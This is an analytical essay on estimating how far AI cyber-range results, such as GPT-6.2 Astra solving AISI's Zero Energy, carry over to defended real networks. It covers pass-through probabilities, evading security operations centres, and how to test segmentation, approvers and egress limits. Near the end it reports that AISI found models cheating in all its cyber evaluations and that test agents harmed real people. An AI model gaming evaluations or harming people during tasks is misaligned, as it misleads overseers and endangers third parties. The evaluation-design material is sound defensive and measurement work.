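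|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32% | 4.8% |
| Range success rate of 78% | 0.28% | 4.2% |
| The range already had multi-party authorization | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| All five pass-through probabilities halved | 0.01% | 4.5% |
| All five doubled | 10% | 14% |
| 1% chance of a shared weakness | | 1.2% |
| 20% chance of a shared weakness | | 18% |

The success rate on the range affects the answer least, although it is the only measured number in the calculation. Another fifty runs of Zero Energy would hardly change the answer for this target.

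Errors in the five pass-through probabilities compound if they all go in the same direction. Doubling all five multiplies their product by 32. The errors are likely to align because one person or team usually makes all five estimates, and someone who trusts the company's firewall rules probably trusts its approval system too.

When the calculation includes a shared weakness, making the five defenses twice as good only lowers the total from 4.8% to 4.5%. A company with these numbers should look for weaknesses its defenses share before it spends more on any single defense. If it has already searched thoroughly and believes the chance of a shared weakness is well below 1%, improving individual defenses becomes important again.

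The third row is for a control that accounts of a test don't mention, such as multi-party authorization in Zero Energy. If the range did have that control, a target with the same version gets no discount for it.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If every attempt has the same independent 0.324% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.00324)¹⁰⁰ = 28%

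At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per solve in Zero Energy, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000. Each attempt on a better-defended network would probably cost more, but hardly enough to deter a serious criminal group. Attempts also seem to be increasing. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

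The 28% is correct only if the attempts are independent, which depends on what the pass-through probabilities mean. A value of 0.3 for the hardware keys could mean that any attacker gets past them three times in ten. It could also mean that three companies in ten have set them up badly, in which case an attacker stopped by properly configured keys will be stopped again on the next attempt. If all five values have this second meaning, 100 attempts raise the chance of success only from 0.32% to 0.36%. Real defenses are somewhere between the two.

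The 4.8% figure is even easier to misuse, because repeated attempts on the same company aren't fully independent. The pump manufacturer either has the shared weakness or doesn't, and more attempts can't create one. If the rest of the chain is still independent, the chance of a breach after 100 attempts is about 31%, not the 99% that comes from treating the whole 4.8% as independent. The 99% is the chance that at least one of 100 separate companies would be breached by one attempt each, if each has its own 5% chance of such a fault, so a regulator overseeing them all might reasonably be much more worried than any one company.

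Detection limits the number of attempts, because a failed attack can warn the defenders. Assume that after each failure there is some chance that staff discover the attempt and shut the attacker out for good. The attacker plans up to 100 attempts:

| Chance of being shut out after a failure | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 0.65% |

A SOC that catches only one failed attempt in ten therefore removes most of the benefit of trying again, provided that it closes the way in and doesn't just disconnect one machine. But attackers also learn from failure, which makes trying again more useful. A second agent can start with a blocked agent's notes on the endpoint software.

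### When multiplication misleads

Multiplying works only if the model could carry out the same attack at the target until it reached the extra defense. Sometimes the defense requires a different attack from the beginning, and then the success rate on the range is weak evidence of whether the model would succeed.

An air gap is the clearest case because it rules out the live experiments that the Astra models relied on. Multiplying 0.9 by the chance that a USB drive crosses the gap assumes that a program prepared in advance would do as well as a model with a live connection, and the range result is no evidence for that. Instead of 0.9, the calculation needs an estimate of the prepared program's chance of success.

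A SOC can have a similar effect. A model that has to avoid detection can't try hundreds of passwords or scan every machine, as it could if nobody were watching. It has to work slowly, use fewer tools and give up some promising routes because they would attract attention. Its chance of reaching the objective would fall even if the defenders never noticed it. A separate factor for being caught doesn't include this loss, so the formula can overstate the danger.

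A chain calculated for one route can also understate the danger, because an attacker can try others. Suppose three independent routes lead to the drawings, each with a 10% chance of success. An attacker who can try all three has a 27% chance of reaching them, but the chain for one route gives 10%. Phishing was such a second route in the federal agency exercise that CISA (2024) published. A pass-through probability has to include alternative routes, or the calculation has to cover each route separately.

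Defenses can also depend on one another too strongly to have separate factors. For instance, a transfer limit protects much less if the SOC is slow. It is better to estimate the combined effect of such a pair and enter one number.

To decide whether to multiply, a reader can go through the steps of a successful run and imagine repeating them at the target. If most steps would still work and one or two would meet a new obstacle, the formula is a reasonable approximation. If the plan would fail at the outset, the test result is evidence of general skill and shouldn't be used as the first factor.

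### Discounts in time, money and months

A discount can raise the estimated time or cost of an attack instead of lowering the success rate. If the extra defenses made GPT-6.2 Astra's work in Zero Energy three times as long and expensive, a median run would take 46 hours and cost about $500. The time is more useful than the cost because a company can compare it with how fast its SOC responds. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) argues that a price of $168 per solve is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker, and the same is true of $500.

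Such a discount also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model's median run in Zero Energy was 2.8 times faster and 2.6 times cheaper. That speedup would have nearly offset a defense that triples the attacker's time.

News coverage wrongly compared the model's fastest run, which took about five hours, with the five months that AISI spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent those months building the test. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much faster the model is than human attackers.

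A delay in months expresses how much later models reach the harder target than the easier one. Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, came out in September. The gap is about five months, but it is a rough figure:

- Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in 11 of 11. By the same standard of success, the gap might be shorter.
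- GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed that.
- AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.
- Neither range had defenders, so the five months don't include any delay from a SOC.

Adding another five months for each additional defense would have no basis, since no model has a dated success against a fully hardened target.

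AISI's research on task length offers another way to estimate a delay. It measures how long the cyber tasks are that AI can complete on its own, and ITPro reports that this length doubled every eight months at first and, by February 2026, in under five. If an attack on the hardened target is k times as long as one that models can already complete, and the doubling time is D, then

delay = D × log₂(k)

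An attack eight times as long takes three doublings, or 24 months at the older pace and at most 15 at the newer one. The strongest models since February have improved faster still, according to AISI, so even 15 months may be too long. The method also treats a defense as extra work. That is plausible for strict segmentation, which gives the attacker more machines to get through, but not for an approver who has to be persuaded or a SOC that can end the attack.

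One practical advantage of stating the discount as a delay instead of a percentage is that a delay gives a date for repeating the assessment. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC interprets AISI's work as showing that models with freely downloadable weights trail the best models by four to six months. The NCSC expects downloadable models to reach Astra's level of cyber ability during 2027. A company that relies on OpenAI's safeguards to keep most criminals away from such a model should expect to lose that protection then.

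The remaining option is to list only what the test demonstrated and give no number. This avoids false precision and is close to what AISI does when it describes its result alongside the conditions. It may be the most honest choice for a reader who can't estimate the pass-through probabilities to within a factor of ten. But a board setting a budget will turn the list into a number anyway, usually without stating it. Some members will assume the missing defenses would have stopped everything, and others will assume nothing would have been stopped. A calculation with weak inputs at least lets them see which input they disagree about.

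### The dispute over the size of the discount

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) gives the most careful official interpretation of Zero Energy. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote this blog post for all organizations, and it appeared on the day AISI published its results. It gives reasons for both a large discount and a small one.

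The main argument for a heavy discount is that nobody was defending the network. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh wrote that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. AISI similarly says that real attackers would first have to get into the network, then avoid or outpace whoever is watching it. Mathur, a technology journalist, objects that readers can easily miss the difference between breaking into an organization and starting inside it. The test provides no data for estimating the factor for getting in.

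These are good reasons to expect a lower success rate, but they don't establish how much lower. If a model hasn't shown it can evade a SOC, its pass-through probability could still be 0.02 or 0.6. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thinks attacks like these would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if the defenders respond in time. If the attacks are detectable, the size of the discount depends mostly on how quickly the SOC acts, and a company that has never measured its response time doesn't know what discount to apply.

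Those who favor a small discount can cite AISI's description of its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". Engadget quotes the institute as saying that the models' new behavior suggests abilities beyond those it reported. Help Net Security notes that AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A person could supply what an agent lacks, such as a phone call to an approver.

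However, a floor is hard to use when the model always solves the range, because the success rate can't rise above 100%. Any additional ability would have to appear as a higher chance of getting past defenses that the range didn't include. AISI's claim is therefore a reason to choose higher pass-through probabilities, not to omit them.

The other argument for a small discount is that many real networks are weaker than Zero Energy. Haigh called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks. KBY Technologies adds that he meant particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic protections, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, the NCSC's more demanding standard. Evidence from ordinary incidents fits this. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents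 at large organizations in the NCSC's annual review began in one of four ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, a stolen but valid account, or a remote access service. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell, who has worked in the field for more than 20 years, told ITPro he was frustrated that default passwords were still a topic.

The argument is convincing for these networks, and some may need no discount. It has little bearing on an organization that really has the five defenses, but it is a good reason for an organization to check that it has them, because many of the victims presumably thought they were reasonably secure.

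AISI lists safeguards, initial access and active defenders among the remaining barriers to an attack. Mathur doubts that these barriers would meaningfully stop one as things stand. He gives no evidence about organizations with a strong SOC, so his view is more a warning about the average company than an estimate for a hardened one.

The third position is that no single discount can be right. Thesis9 notes that Zero Energy's simplicity both helps and hinders an attacker, so even the direction of the correction can differ between targets. An average discount would also fit neither side of the divide that an earlier NCSC assessment of the threat up to 2027 predicted, between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that become more vulnerable.

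Multiplying the average chances of getting past each defense can be badly misleading when companies differ in how well they maintain their defenses. Suppose each company in a group has five defenses. Half the companies maintain theirs well, so an attacker gets past each defense 10% of the time, and the other half neglect theirs, so the attacker gets past each one 50% of the time. The average for each defense is 30%, and multiplying the five averages gives a 0.24% chance of getting past all five. The actual average chance is 1.6%, almost all of it from the neglectful half, where the chance is 3.1%, compared with 0.001% in the careful half.

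The third position is the best supported, as long as it isn't used as an excuse for making no estimate. A discount is defensible if it specifies the target, the objective and the attacker's starting position, and gives a reason for every factor. A general rule such as "divide range results by ten" would discount far too much for the average company, and possibly too much for an organization whose expensive defenses are badly connected.

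### How to report a discounted result

A report about a hardened target should give probabilities in numbers as well as words, because words can obscure large differences. NCSC assessments use a standard yardstick that ties each term, such as "realistic possibility" or "likely", to a range of probabilities. This is better than letting writers choose their own terms, but the yardstick is coarse at the low end. Its lowest term, "remote chance", covers everything up to about 5%, so the estimates of 0.32% and 4.8% would get the same label although the second is fifteen times the first.

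It should also keep the measured result apart from the assumptions, name the input that matters most, and state when the estimate expires. For the pump manufacturer with its five new defenses, the wording could be:

> In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra reached its objective in all 12 runs. Its safeguards were off, it started inside the network, and nobody responded to alerts. The true success rate on that range is probably above 78%. The company's design server has five defenses that the test lacked, had only in part, or did not report. Nobody has measured how well they work against this model. Under the company's assumptions, one attempt from a similar starting position to steal the drawings would succeed about 0.3% of the time if the defenses share no weakness, and about 5% of the time if there is a 5% chance that one weakness bypasses all five. Other plausible assumptions give results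 from 0.01% to 18%, and the chance of a shared weakness affects the result most. The estimate does not cover sabotage, repeated attempts or an attacker with human accomplices. The company will revise it by March 2027, or earlier if a new model solves a range with active defenders.

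## How to test the missing defenses directly

Most pass-through probabilities in a discount are guesses, but an evaluator can measure some of them. In the basic experiment, the evaluator runs the same model many times on the same range, half the time with one defense on and half with it off. The success rate with the defense on, divided by the rate with it off, is the pass-through probability to use in the chain formula.

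### Switching one defense on and off

Suppose a model reaches the pump manufacturer's design server in 18 of 20 runs when the network is flat, and in 10 of 20 when firewall rules divide it. The factor for segmentation is then 50% / 90% = 0.56, close to the 0.5 the company had assumed.

The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes, so both sets of runs need the same model version, time limit, token budget and agent software. The evaluator should also run the two versions in random order, so that a repair to the range halfway through affects both equally. Some switches change more than one defense. For example, virtualization-based security in Windows supports both Credential Guard and memory integrity, so the evaluator has to switch those two separately to find out which one stopped the model.

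Testers also have to restore every machine between runs, because later runs would otherwise look too successful. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), one AI model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made on the same target.

The results of even a perfect comparison on one network may depend on that network's peculiarities. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a partial remedy used in tests of automated defenders. Before each run, the researchers randomly chose whether simulated employees were active, which of two strategies the attacker followed, and which of three machines to remove. This is easy to do, but removing a print server changes a network far less than switching to another company's network would.

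### How many runs it takes

Twenty runs of each version are about the minimum for telling 90% success from 50%. The usual formula allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and demands an 80% chance of detecting a real one:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5))² / (0.9 − 0.5)² ≈ 19.4

Here n is the number of runs for each version, and 0.7 is the average of the two rates. A stricter calculation for small samples gives about 25 runs for each version. With ten runs of each, a typical outcome would be nine successes on one version and five on the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time.

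Smaller differences and rarer successes need many more runs:

| Success rates to tell apart | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | About 20 |
| 90% and 80% | About 200 |
| 10% and 5% | About 435 |
| 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |

Twenty runs of each version are enough to show that a defense matters, but too few to measure its strength well. In the segmentation example, the 95% interval around 0.56 extends from about 0.35 to 0.88. About 130 runs of each version would narrow it to between 0.46 and 0.67. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in Zero Energy, those 260 runs would cost about $44,000, which a government institute could afford if the test needs no human participants.

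A strong defense creates a different problem, because the model may never succeed. Even if it fails in all 12 runs, its true success rate could be as high as 22%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the model has to fail 299 times in a row, and to show that it is below 0.3%, about 1,000 times. At the median time and cost for Zero Energy, 1,000 runs would take 21 months one after another and cost $168,000. The real figures would probably be higher, since a failing model often continues until its budget runs out.

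Evaluators can estimate a low success rate by measuring an attack in stages. Suppose the attack has three stages and the model completes each one 20% of the time, so it succeeds overall 0.8% of the time. Twenty complete runs would most likely show no successes. But if the evaluator saves the state of the range whenever a run completes a stage, later runs can start from there, and a few dozen runs per stage give a usable estimate. The saved states have to come from real runs and include the alerts the attacker has already caused, because a model that starts stage three without those alerts would do better than one that had to complete the earlier stages.

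### Testing the defenses together

Only runs with both segmentation and a SOC switched on can show their combined effect. Suppose each alone cuts the success rate from 90% to 45%. Multiplying the factors predicts 22.5% with both. The true figure might be 5%, because segmentation slows the attacker and gives the SOC more time. It might be 45% if an attacker who gets past either defense can use the same administrator account to disable the other.

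Testing all 32 combinations of five defenses 20 times each would take 640 runs. It would be cheaper to test the range with no extra defenses, with each defense alone, and with all five together. These seven set-ups would take 140 runs, or about $24,000 in model costs. If the result with all five is well above the product of the separate factors, the evaluator should look for a shared weakness.

Another five set-ups, each with one defense removed from the full set, would show which defense the others depend on. They are most useful when the model almost never succeeds against all five defenses together. If removing the SOC then raises the model's success rate to 40% and removing the egress limit doesn't change it, the company knows to protect the SOC's budget.

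### Starting outside and inside the network

Mathur describes outside and inside starts for AISI's next version of Zero Energy, and these would allow a similar comparison. Dividing the success rate from outside by the rate from inside would measure the factor by which having to get in first reduces success.

AISI should rerun GPT-6.2 Astra from both positions. If it tests only newer models, nobody can separate the effect of the planned stronger isolation from the effect of a better model. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says AISI also plans to test other companies' models, which would show whether only the Astra models find the route through Zero Energy.

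The American consultancy Booz Allen has already compared AI attacks from two starting points. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it started with a stolen employee login. It also succeeded from outside with no login, where every other model failed. Such tests need to keep the agent software constant, because the article also reports that a cheap program was enough to erase Booz Allen's ranking of the models.

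If the range has no employees to phish, starting the model outside the network can give misleading results, because a model that fails to get in has failed only against the servers.

### Physical machines for hardware protection

When a hardware feature doesn't work properly inside virtual machines, the evaluator can add a few physical laptops and servers to an otherwise virtual network. Credential Guard may need only newer virtual machines on suitable hosts.

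Buying physical machines is usually a minor part of the cost of testing on them. Testers can reset a virtual machine in minutes, but a physical one needs a fresh installation, and its firmware may need checking too. Each simultaneous run also needs its own set of machines. But the test then includes the protection as a real company would have it, with the actual chip and firmware.

The result can still be wrong if the protected secret is never where an attacker would look for it. If no administrator signs in to an ordinary machine in the range, switching on Credential Guard would have no effect, and a reader might conclude that it is useless. The evaluator therefore needs simulated staff who sign in to the machines, including a technician who occasionally repairs a salesman's laptop. New machines with perfect settings, however, make the protection look better than it is at a company that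 has left it off on half its computers.

### Human approvers

A range can test without people whether the model can switch off the approval rule or forge an approval. If the model can do either in most runs, it hardly matters how good the approvers are.

Otherwise the test needs people who approve requests as part of a job, with the attacker's requests mixed in among honest ones. If there are 40 honest requests for each false one, 20 runs with one false request each require 800 honest requests. Someone has to write these to fit the fictional company's projects and staff, which probably costs more than the approvers' time. The evaluator gets a measured refusal rate, for which there is currently no public figure.

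Approvers who know that the experiment is about fraud will read requests more carefully than usual. With an ethics committee's consent, the evaluator can tell them the study is about office work and explain the deception afterwards. The evaluator also has to count the honest requests they refuse, so that an approver who refuses everything doesn't look like a good one. The requests should be split among several approvers, because the results of sending twenty to one person would mostly reflect that person.

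### An objective large enough for egress limits

The password hash in Zero Energy was too small to test an egress limit. To test one, the evaluator can put a terabyte of model weights in the range and require the AI to get a usable copy onto a machine that stands in for the internet. The range also needs ordinary outgoing traffic, because any transfer would be conspicuous without it.

The main drawback is time. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte takes 9.3 days to transfer, so 20 runs would take about six months one after another. An evaluator could use a 10-gigabyte file instead, which would take 2.2 hours at the same speed. But the SOC would then have 2.2 hours to notice the transfer instead of nine days, so the limit would look much weaker than it is.

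The weights of a freely available model make a better test file than random filler, which can't be compressed the way real weights can and so would make the limit look too strong. The theft would count as successful if the stolen copy still works after some retraining.

Segmentation is easier to test because the evaluator only has to change firewall rules. The range should include shared update, backup and administration systems, or the segmentation will be stronger than almost any company's. To test an air gap, a person can carry a USB drive across it once a day, or a script can simulate this. The test measures whether the model can work with such slow feedback, but the chance that an employee carries an infected drive has to be estimated separately.

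### A staffed SOC

The SOC is the most important of the five defenses to measure and the most expensive. Sperisen and colleagues recommend including active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and their own results show why older tests have become less informative. In RAND's earlier study, people worked on a set of CTF challenges for eight hours with chatbots from August 2025. They almost never solved the harder ones, and the AI made no statistically significant difference. RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, with prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. It solved each one in under an hour and all of them for less than $20.

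The RAND study had no defenders, so it provides no evidence of how far a SOC would lower the success rate. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

In April 2026, AISI said it wanted to simulate networks with endpoint detection and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Eight months later, Zero Energy had endpoint protection but still had no incident responders.

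Staffing is a large part of the reason. Staffing one SOC seat around the clock takes at least four people, since a week has 168 hours. If two analysts are always on duty at an assumed $100 an hour each, two weeks of monitoring cost about $67,000, or 400 times the model cost of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run. Running several attacks in the same two weeks would lower the cost per run.

The analysts shouldn't know when an attack will start or whether there will be one. If they do, they will take every odd login seriously, and the measured response time will be too short. The evaluator should choose the starting times at random, include weeks without an attack, and have simulated employees cause the usual false alarms. Even then, after ten attacks by the same model on the same network, the analysts will recognize its patterns of attack, so the evaluator should use more than one team and compare each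 team's early runs with its late ones.

Some tests stop at the first alert and count the attack as a failure. This overrates the defense, since the AI defenders in *Synthetic APTs* often noticed the attacker and still lost machines. A run should continue until the attacker reaches the objective, loses all access or uses up a generous budget. Testers should record when the first alert occurs and when the attacker is evicted, because the half-life in the race calculation depends on the eviction time.

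Defenders can also win a test by switching everything off. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, each defensive action carries a penalty, and the defender with the best overall score did well largely because it intervened less. A company could base these penalties on its own experience, for instance by counting an hour without the order system as a $20,000 loss.

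Locked Shields, a yearly exercise run by NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia, shows that a large exercise can combine physical equipment with live defending teams. For the 2026 exercise, the training organization Sans Institute built a working power generation system with close to 70 physical control devices and 100 virtual machines, according to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*. Sixteen teams had to defend it against live attack while keeping the power on, and a mistake could visibly slow a turbine or open a breaker.

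The most useful feature of Locked Shields for measurement is its number of teams. If 16 teams defend identical systems against the same AI attacker, the spread of their results shows how much the outcome depends on the team. But Locked Shields is a training exercise, and its defenders know that an attack is coming, so its results would probably make an ordinary SOC look faster than it is. An evaluator should therefore copy the equipment and the teams but not announce when the attack will start.

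### Tests at the organization itself

The SOC on a test range is still a substitute for the target's own. In November 2026 the NCSC launched its Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme, which approves companies to carry out realistic attacks on critical organizations that want to test their own defenses. The testers first study the customer's technology and exposure, then write an attack plan for that customer instead of following a fixed list of techniques. The NCSC is starting with a minimal version of the scheme to test demand and refine the method.

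The customer can choose a full attack from outside or an "assumed breach" that starts inside the network. Starting inside can be more valuable for organizations with mature security because the test focuses on what an intruder could reach, according to the NCSC, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues advice on cyber adversary simulation*. A simulation typically takes 8 to 12 weeks, according to Mondaq's *NCSC Publishes Guidance And Scheme Documents For Cyber Adversary Simulation Scheme*. The customer and the testers agree beforehand which business effects to avoid, and the customer may pause or stop the test at any time.

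Such a test includes the real approvers, the real hardware and the old systems that a range leaves out. However, it is one attack by one human team, so it doesn't produce a success rate. No power grid operator will switch off its SOC to provide a control group. If the customer stops the test early to protect a service, the outcome may look like a successful defense.

An evaluator could combine the two methods by having the same human testers attack both the real organization and the range. If the range's SOC evicts them in four hours and the organization's takes three days, the AI results from that range understate the organization's risk. Running the AI model on the live network would be more direct but riskier, as AISI learned in July 2026 when its test agents took harmful action against real people.

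Testers can also make a before-and-after comparison on a live network. In ITPro's *NCSC puts critical infrastructure to the test with new assessment scheme*, Andrew Costis of the security company AttackIQ says that teams should repeat the relevant attack after fixing a weakness to check whether the fix works. His company works in this area, but the advice is sound.

### Results that stay unpublished

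An AI company or a defense ministry that learns how a model got past its SOC has good reasons not to publish the details. The route may take months to close. Even a list of the defenses that worked helps an attacker prepare, and so does a full description of the range if it closely copies a real network. So the public evidence will probably keep coming from less sensitive targets.

Some disclosure is still possible. AISI used AI models to search its own cloud systems for misconfigurations and published a case study. It reported that it found some, that the methods with more human involvement gave more conclusive results, and that its monitoring had flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials. After repairing the faults found in a test, an organization at SL4 could similarly publish the number of runs, the starting position, the types of defenses present and whether the model reached its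 objective.

Voluntary disclosure is biased because organizations prefer to announce tests that went well. Registering tests in advance reduces this bias. Providers in the NCSC scheme must register every engagement before it starts, so the NCSC will know how many took place. It could publish totals without naming anyone, for example that testers reached their objective in 12 of 40 engagements. Regulators could see individual results, since the NCSC designed the scheme partly to give them evidence about the organizations they oversee.

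### What a published range result should state

Testers need to check that a model's successes are real, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model might take the answer from the scoring software without attacking the target. Booz Allen's *the offensive frontier ai as the attacker* bases its scores on network traffic and machine logs instead of the model's own claims, which is a good rule for any range.

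A published range result should include the following facts:

- the model version, its safeguards, tools and budget, and any human help
- how many runs the testers started, excluded and counted as successes, and why they excluded any
- the starting position, including any logins
- the objective, and how much data had to leave the network
- which of the five defenses were present, and whether each could block an action or only record it
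- whether the designers planted a route, and what kinds of weakness the successful runs used
- the patch date and any known departures from the design
- who responded to alerts, what they knew beforehand, and the times of first detection and eviction
- which services the defenders interrupted
- how the testers confirmed each success and checked for cheating
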